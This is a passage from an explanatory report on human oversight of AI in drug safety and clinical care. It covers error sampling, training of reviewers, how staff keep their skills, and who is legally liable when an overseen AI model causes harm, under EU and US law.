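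The average does not show how much accuracy differed between types of report. Match scores, which measure how well the extracted fields agreed with the right answers, ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical studies and from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes. For published articles they ranged from 67% to 100%, but the sample was too small for firm statistics. Before relying on such a model, a company needs to know which fields score lowest, because a wrong outcome could cause staff to miss a death, which is far more serious than a wrong postcode.

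Because only four people took part, some of the time saved may be due to differences in how fast they worked. The figures also do not include the errors that remained after the check. If reviewers caught 90% of the 2.4 errors per case, about one error would remain for every four cases, or about 12,000 in 50,000 cases. Many would be trivial, but a company cannot know how many without checking a sample of finished cases against the sources.

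About 67 of 69 entries on these forms are right, and CIOMS points out that people miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones. Highlighting in the source document can also draw reviewers' attention away from facts the model missed, which aren't highlighted, so training should have reviewers read the text without highlighting first.

### A model that predicts causality

Another company built a model to predict whether its physicians would judge that a medicine had caused an event. It used solicited reports, which companies gather through organised programmes such as patient support.

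1. Experienced drug safety physicians helped to develop a decision tree called CASCADE. It asks, for example, whether the product's official information already lists the event and whether the timing is plausible, so it can give a written reason for its answer.
2. The tree provided the structure for a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of connected factors. These include the reporter's opinion, other possible causes, and whether the event came back when the patient took the medicine again.
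3. The company trained the network on 50,000 cases that medical experts had already assessed, and tested it on 20,000 others.

The network had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a positive predictive value of 77.8%. A version with a structure learned from the same data did worse, which suggests that the physicians' knowledge helped.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 medicine-event pairs, physicians might consider 400 related. The model would flag 360 of these and miss 40, and it would also flag about 103 pairs that the physicians consider unrelated. False alarms take up reviewers' time, but the missed pairs are more dangerous because the causality judgement helps determine whether a company must send a report to regulators quickly. Reviewers who checked only the flagged pairs would never see the missed ones.

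These percentages measure agreement with the company's own physicians, and CIOMS notes that experts often disagree about causality. A reviewer who rejects a prediction may therefore be right. If the physicians had been too quick to blame patients' underlying illnesses, the model would have reproduced their error and still scored well. The company had few well-labelled cases from elsewhere, so nobody knows how the model would perform on medicines outside the company's data.

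The developers also list information that would improve the model, such as better data on how soon a reaction usually follows a medicine, and whether the event is a symptom of a condition the patient already has or of one that another medicine is treating. Medical reviewers can use this list to decide what to check themselves. CIOMS classes the use as lower-risk because it covers only solicited reports on marketed medicines, so the figures don't justify using the model in clinical trials.

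### What a clean sample can hide

Checking every AI output is expensive, and it looks wasteful when the AI makes few errors. CIOMS describes a company that uses AI to translate incoming reports into English and has a vendor's human translators check the translations. Fewer than 10% of the translations now need correction, and the team is considering checking only a sample.

Suppose a company checks 300 cases, chosen at random from 50,000, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. An error rate of 1% would still mean 500 errors in the 50,000 cases.

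Now suppose 2% of the cases are of a critical kind, such as reports of deaths or of harm to unborn babies. There are 1,000 of these, but the sample will contain only about six. The general formula for the upper limit after *n* checks without an error is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 6, the limit is about 39%, so the clean sample is compatible with errors in about 390 of the 1,000 critical cases. Even if the model got one critical case in five wrong, a set of six would contain no errors about 26% of the time. The sample may also contain fewer than six critical cases, and about one sample in 17 would contain two or fewer.

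The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the company divides the cases into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each. The table shows how many errors could remain if the checks find none, at 95% confidence for each figure taken alone.

| Plan | Critical cases checked | Possible errors in 1,000 critical cases | Other cases checked | Possible errors in 49,000 other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
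| 300 at random | About 6 | About 390 | About 294 | About 500 |
| 150 from each group | 150 | About 20 | 150 | About 970 |
| 300 from each group | 300 | About 10 | 300 | About 490 |

The second plan takes no more work than the first. It provides somewhat less certainty about ordinary cases but much more about critical ones. A company could also check all 1,000 critical cases and sample the rest.

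The most serious mistake staff can make when designing these samples is to let the model decide which cases are critical. If it misses a death, the case goes into the ordinary group, which few people check. Staff should instead define the strata using something independent of the model, such as a plain search of the source documents for words like "died", "admitted" and "pregnant". A search will miss misspellings and unusual phrases, so staff still need to check the ordinary group.

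Another mistake is to add up the results without weighting them. If staff find 3 errors in 150 critical cases (2%) and none in 150 others, the raw error rate is 1%. But critical cases make up only 2% of the total, so the best estimate of the error rate across all cases is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%. The 2% error rate among critical cases matters more for safety than either overall figure.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error in the cases they read. If they catch only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1.2% instead of 1%, or roughly 620 errors in 50,000 cases. A company therefore has to test its checkers before it can interpret their results.

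Random checks are useless for some tasks because the cases staff need to find are too rare. CIOMS gives the example of a database of a million reports in which 10% have one duplicate. A randomly chosen pair of reports has a 1 in 10 million chance of being duplicates, so staff could check pairs for years without finding one that the software missed. They need a test set with known duplicates, but CIOMS warns that sets enriched this way can make a model look better than it is.

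### Training for four roles

The exercises in this table are suggestions.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Case processor | Find what the form leaves out or gets wrong | Check 20 pre-filled forms, five of which contain a planted error |
| Medical reviewer | Judge causality independently of the model | Write an opinion before seeing the prediction, then explain any change |
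| Signal analyst | Tell a change in patients from a change in software | Explain a sudden rise in reports, using the original documents and the log of updates |
| EU Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance | Decide when to stop a model and which cases to reopen | Handle a simulated failure that went unnoticed for three weeks |

As with AI-written notes, case processors should list the main facts from the source before they open the form: the patient, the suspected medicine, the event, the key dates and anything that makes the case serious, such as a hospital stay. Trainers should plant some errors that leave every field plausibly filled. For example, the form might list the patient's regular blood pressure tablet as the suspect and the new antibiotic as a medicine taken at the same time but not suspected. A processor who only looks for blank or odd-looking fields will miss this error. Trainers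 should also include reports about a mother and her baby, because a model can easily attach the event to the wrong one.

Medical reviewers need practice in asking for missing information. Suppose a man develops a rash after starting a new medicine, and the model predicts that the two are unrelated because he has a history of eczema. A good reviewer asks where the rash appeared, whether it looked like his usual eczema and whether it faded when he stopped the medicine. If the file does not contain the answers, the reviewer should contact the reporter before deciding. Practice cases should also include some in which the model's prediction is correct.

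Because experts remember famous signals, trainers of signal analysts can take data from an old signal, invent new names for the medicine and the event's discoverers, and mix the data with false alarms. One false alarm might come from a coding update that moved reports of "feeling faint" into the same category as loss of consciousness, so that recorded blackouts double in a week although patients are no worse off. Like pharmacists with a ranked list of patients, analysts should also search among the combinations that the model ranked low.

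EU law requires every company that sells medicines in the EU to have a Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance permanently at its disposal, who is responsible for setting up and maintaining its drug safety system. This person should know where the company uses AI, what each model's latest test showed and who can switch the model off, but does not need to check forms. CIOMS recommends including AI in the company's business continuity plan, so the Qualified Person also needs to know whether enough staff can still do the work by hand.

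In the simulated failure, a vendor calls on a Friday to say that an update three weeks ago made the model drop hospital stays from reports in French. The Qualified Person stops using the model for French reports and has staff reread every one received since the update, starting with those marked non-serious. Companies must normally send serious cases to the EU's database within 15 days, so some reports are already late. The Qualified Person sends the late reports first and informs the authorities, then asks the signal analysts to repeat any analysis that used the faulty records. The trainer can make the exercise harder by revealing that two of the three people who read French have left.

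### How newcomers learn when AI does the routine cases

CIOMS expects AI to relieve staff of repetitive work so they can concentrate on more complex questions. It also expects the workforce to become smaller, less diverse and less experienced, and compares this to what happens when companies move work abroad. Some staff may resent the change, since developers train some of the models on the staff's own past decisions.

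The two expectations conflict because complex cases need judgement, which people have traditionally gained from routine ones. Someone who has processed a thousand reports of ordinary rashes is more likely to notice the one that mentions blisters in the mouth, which can be an early sign of a life-threatening skin reaction. A newcomer who sees only the cases that were difficult for a model lacks this background, and may treat every case as alarming or treat none of them that way.

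There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in drug safety. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors did not get worse after working with AI, but each had already done at least 100 examinations without it. The trial therefore does not show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

A cautious company could have newcomers process a broad set of archived cases on their own before they see any AI output. They would then compare their records with those of experienced colleagues and discuss the differences. After this training, they would still process some live cases without AI. They could also spend time with medical reviewers and signal analysts to learn how an error such as a wrong date affects later work.

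If AI saved 20 minutes per case, a company with 50,000 cases a year would save nearly 17,000 hours. Having staff do one case in ten by hand would use about 1,700 of those hours, roughly one person's working year. Besides training staff, this would let the company run the model on the same cases and compare the results. Disagreements would reveal errors by both staff and the model, and the agreed answers would give the company new material for testing the model's next version.

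Managers under pressure to cut costs may object to paying people to do what software can do. CIOMS warns on its project page that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value people add and weaken a system designed to capture the details needed to judge whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction. Companies that want experienced medical reviewers in ten years will have to give beginners ordinary cases to work on now.

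## Who answers for a harm when a human was overseeing the AI?

Doctors, hospitals and AI manufacturers can all be liable for the same harm. Doctors and hospitals are usually liable for carelessness. In the EU, a Directive covering software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 will make the manufacturer of a defective AI model liable even if nobody was careless. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error. But a model can be wrong without being defective. A patient harmed by such a mistake generally has to show that somebody was at fault, and the overseer is often the easiest person to blame.

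### One clot, two mistakes

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness. Her scan shows a blood clot in her lung, but it is easy to overlook. The hospital uses a commercial AI model to read such scans. In one scenario, the model reports no clot, and the doctor agrees and sends her home. In the other, the model flags the clot, but the doctor mistakes the flag for a false alarm and sends her home. In both, she collapses that night and survives with permanent heart damage.

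| Possible claim | Doctor follows a wrong output | Doctor overrides a correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Against the doctor, for negligence | Would a careful doctor have relied on the result for this patient? | Would a careful doctor have dismissed the flag, and on what grounds? |
| Against the hospital, for the doctor's negligence or its own | Did it test the model and tell staff what it misses? | Did it tolerate so many false alarms that staff stopped looking? |
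| Against the manufacturer, for a defective product | Was the model less safe than the public is entitled to expect? | Hard to argue, because the output was right |

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence normally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The doctor clearly owed this patient a duty, so the dispute would be about breach and cause.

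When the doctor follows the wrong output, it helps her defence if she looked at the scan herself and the model had been tested on similar patients. It hurts her defence if the patient had low oxygen and a swollen leg, both typical of a clot, or if the records show that she never opened the scan. When she overrides the correct output, the flag is evidence that she was warned. A note made at the time, giving a medical reason for dismissing the flag, could matter a great deal. In either case, she could also argue that treatment would have come too late to prevent the damage.

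The standard of care is the level of skill the law expects of doctors. In the United States, it traditionally depends on what doctors normally do, but some states have moved to what a reasonable doctor would do (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Under the traditional standard, doctors who rely on a model face less legal risk as more of their colleagues rely on it, even if they all check its output badly. Under the newer standard, a court can more easily find a common practice careless. Following or overriding a model is not negligent in itself under either standard.

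The two countries also differ in who decides. American jurors choose between medical experts hired by the two sides, while German judges appoint independent experts, whose opinion often settles the case.

Hospitals commonly answer for the negligence of doctors they employ, though many American doctors are independent contractors. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by ignoring a manufacturer's warning or giving doctors only 90 seconds to review each scan. Once the AI Act's duty to assign competent and supported overseers applies, a patient's lawyer could cite a breach as evidence of carelessness. There is no EU-wide law on fault in the use of AI. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, so national law still governs these claims.

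### When the model itself is defective

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) classes software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats an AI provider as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive does not set an acceptable error rate. Suppose the manufacturer had published a sensitivity of 90% for the clot model. It could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model that catches every clot, and that this patient's clot was among the 10% it had disclosed the model would miss.

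The patient has some good replies. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with the smoke alarm in the Directive's recitals, a court must take into account its failure to do so. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Reasonably foreseeable use also includes lapses in a user's concentration. The recitals give the example of a person operating machinery, but it is just as foreseeable that a tired doctor will skim a scan after the AI has been right a hundred times. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to defend an unsafe design by citing a manual that tells doctors to check everything.

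Opacity would normally make such a claim very hard to prove, so the Directive changes the rules of evidence:

- If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. It can protect trade secrets, but secrecy alone does not excuse the manufacturer.
- If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective. It does the same if the patient shows that the model broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, for instance by not keeping legally required logs.
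- If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain the inner workings of the model.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates.

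Article 13 matters most for overseers. If a defective product and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same. Suppose a court sets damages at €400,000 and finds that the model was defective and the doctor was negligent. The patient can still recover the whole sum from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

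A hospital can itself be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or who substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service. Public funding is unlikely to exempt a hospital, because the recitals treat products made for a publicly funded service as commercial. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model could therefore be liable for a defect in it even if the hospital was not at fault.

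### An uneven start across Europe

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started and 13 had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order third parties to disclose evidence. Those third parties could include a hospital that holds the model's logs. In early December, Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

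National laws will differ slightly even though the Directive aims for uniform rules. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the requirement that a claimant's difficulties be "excessive" before a court presumes a defect, which helps patients.

Models placed on the market before the start date stay under the 1985 Directive, which did not make clear whether software was a product. A large update may bring an old model under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as new. Hospitals should therefore record when each version arrived. If a country is late in putting the new directive into national law, a patient may have to sue a private manufacturer under the old national law, because an EU directive does not by itself create duties between private parties.

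Within the United Kingdom, only Northern Ireland must implement the Directive. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products. Its final report is due in late 2027 (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026)).

### What American courts and medical boards have settled

American courts have decided too few negligence cases involving medical AI for researchers to study them, according to Tacconelli and colleagues. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court can take years.

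Two older Supreme Court decisions on medical devices show how liability can shift towards the overseer. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) held that federal law bars most state-law damages claims over the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's full premarket approval. If a fully approved AI device harmed a patient, the doctor and the hospital might be the only parties left to sue. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had let claims proceed over a device that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older one. The Bayesian Health sepsis software reached the market through this kind of clearance.

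Doctors also answer to the state boards that license them, which can discipline a doctor even if the patient never sues. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, adopted guidance under which doctors are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to justify following an AI's advice.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1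 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court experts.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
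| Rejected that advice and gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged doctors most harshly for rejecting advice to give standard care. In 2020, Americans even rated a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose as more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. Tobia and colleagues note that the AI's advice was wrong for the patient in the two scenarios people rated highest. They predict that the incentive to accept AI advice will grow as AI becomes more common.

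The American figures do not yet support that. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, although the two samples may not be fully comparable. Tacconelli and colleagues also describe accepting and rejecting unusual advice as equivalent, but they counted differences of up to about 0.8 points among the Americans as equivalent, which is more than the 0.71-point penalty. Their claim that doctors are equally safe either way is therefore rather imprecise.

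Radiology experiments are closer to the case of the missed clot. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient if the case did not mention AI, 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

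Information about the AI's errors changed these judgements. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, which tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how often people side with the patient. In the test case, the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The true difference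 is plausibly between about 11 and 33 percentage points. The second radiologist read the scan both earlier and more often, so it is unclear whether the timing or the number of readings influenced participants. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, it is also unknown whether a double reading would help a doctor when the AI misses the abnormality.

Participants in these studies read short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear experts argue over them. The results are therefore better evidence of which way people's sympathies lean than of how often doctors would lose. Those sympathies are a problem for oversight because clinicians already accept many wrong outputs, and fear of lawsuits would push them to accept more. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, study co-author Grayson Baird says that radiologists have an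 incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the burden of unnecessary tests.

### Who answers for a medicine

A medicine is also a product, so in the EU a patient injured by a contaminated injection can generally claim against its manufacturer without proving fault. The claim is the same whether a camera or an operator missed the particle. A contract with the supplier of the inspection software can decide which company ultimately pays, but it cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the patient.

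Regulators can hold a company and its named staff accountable even if no patient was hurt. In the EU, only a Qualified Person can certify a batch. Annex 16 of the GMP guide allows this person to delegate the underlying tasks to trained staff or outside firms. A supplier may therefore run the model that inspects every vial, but it cannot certify the batch. EU countries can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for failing in their duties.

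Drug safety follows a similar pattern. A company may hire a vendor to process reports, and its Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance may delegate particular tasks to qualified people. The company remains responsible for its pharmacovigilance system, and the Qualified Person must keep oversight of it. The law also gives the Qualified Person some power to carry out this duty, since Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires the company to give them enough authority to influence the system's performance.

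In the United States, 21 CFR 211.22 makes a company's own quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting drugs that a contractor has made for it. Executives can also be convicted personally. In *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned rodents in a food warehouse, the Supreme Court upheld a company president's conviction under a law that also governs medicines. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had intended or known of the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. The court accepted that an executive who was powerless to do so would have a defence.

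A medicine maker can therefore use its contract with an AI supplier to secure test data, notice of updates and a promise of compensation, but it cannot transfer its responsibility to the supplier. Suppose a supplier changes the model that inspects vials without telling anyone, and a Qualified Person certifies a batch that the new version inspected badly. She can justify her decision to inspectors if the contract required notice and she had checked the change records and the results of runs with known defects, but not if she had never asked how the company would learn of a change.

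### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the wrong person often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares a human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it by taking the blame, despite having had little control.

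One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and cooling water was escaping. They received much of the blame, though the panel did not show whether the valve had closed. A nurse who watches only deterioration scores at a central station is in a similar position.

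Ben Green takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. A hospital board could apply the first two demands to any model it buys.

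There are good reasons to keep the individual duty, however. A doctor who knows she must answer for a decision has a reason to examine the patient even when the AI's output looks fine. In the flight simulation described earlier, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance. Liability can fall on organisations as well as individuals, and Article 13 stops a manufacturer from avoiding liability to the patient by blaming the overseer.

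These replies address compensation better than they protect doctors' careers, because a hospital or its insurer can pay the damages but cannot take a doctor's place before a medical board. They also leave a gap when a model performs as advertised. If the clot model misses one clot in ten, as its manufacturer disclosed, a court may find no defect. A patient whose clot was missed then gets compensation only if she can show that someone was careless, which gives her lawyer a strong reason to blame the doctor. No-fault compensation for injured patients, which New Zealand and Sweden have in different forms, would weaken that incentive. The Directive allows countries to run such schemes.

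Elish's objection seems right about the nurse who sees only scores, but it is much weaker for a doctor who has the scan, time to read it and the authority to order another test.

### What training can fairly shift onto a person

People can fairly be held answerable for what their training has enabled them to do, as long as their work allows them to do it.

| Fair to expect of a trained overseer | Remains with the hospital, company or manufacturer |
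|---|---|
| Look at the scan, patient or source report before accepting an output | Give enough time and access to do so |
| Notice that a patient is outside the intended use | Find out what the intended use is and tell staff |
| Respond to an alert or pass it on | Choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than staff can answer |
| Report an output that looks wrong | Find errors that show up only across many cases, or in cases no person sees |

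If a clinician signs a training record stating that an AI model misses small clots, the record can count against her when one is missed, because it shows that she knew of the risk. That is reasonable if she had time to look for small clots herself. If the hospital allowed her 90 seconds per scan, the record shows that both she and the hospital knew of a danger she could do little about.

Even well-trained overseers miss some errors. Suppose a hospital qualifies reviewers who catch 80% of wrong outputs. A reviewer who performs at that level and sees 50 wrong outputs in a year will miss about ten, as the hospital could have calculated when it set the pass mark. If one of those errors kills a patient, the miss alone is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless, although a court would judge that decision, not her yearly average.

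A fairer inquiry would give the same case to several other qualified reviewers, under the same time limit and mixed in with ordinary cases, without telling them what happened. If most of them also miss the error, disciplining the original reviewer will not protect the next patient, and the hospital needs to change the model or the way people check it. If nearly all of them catch it, the hospital has good reason to ask what went wrong that day, including whether the original reviewer was careless, exhausted or covering for an absent colleague.
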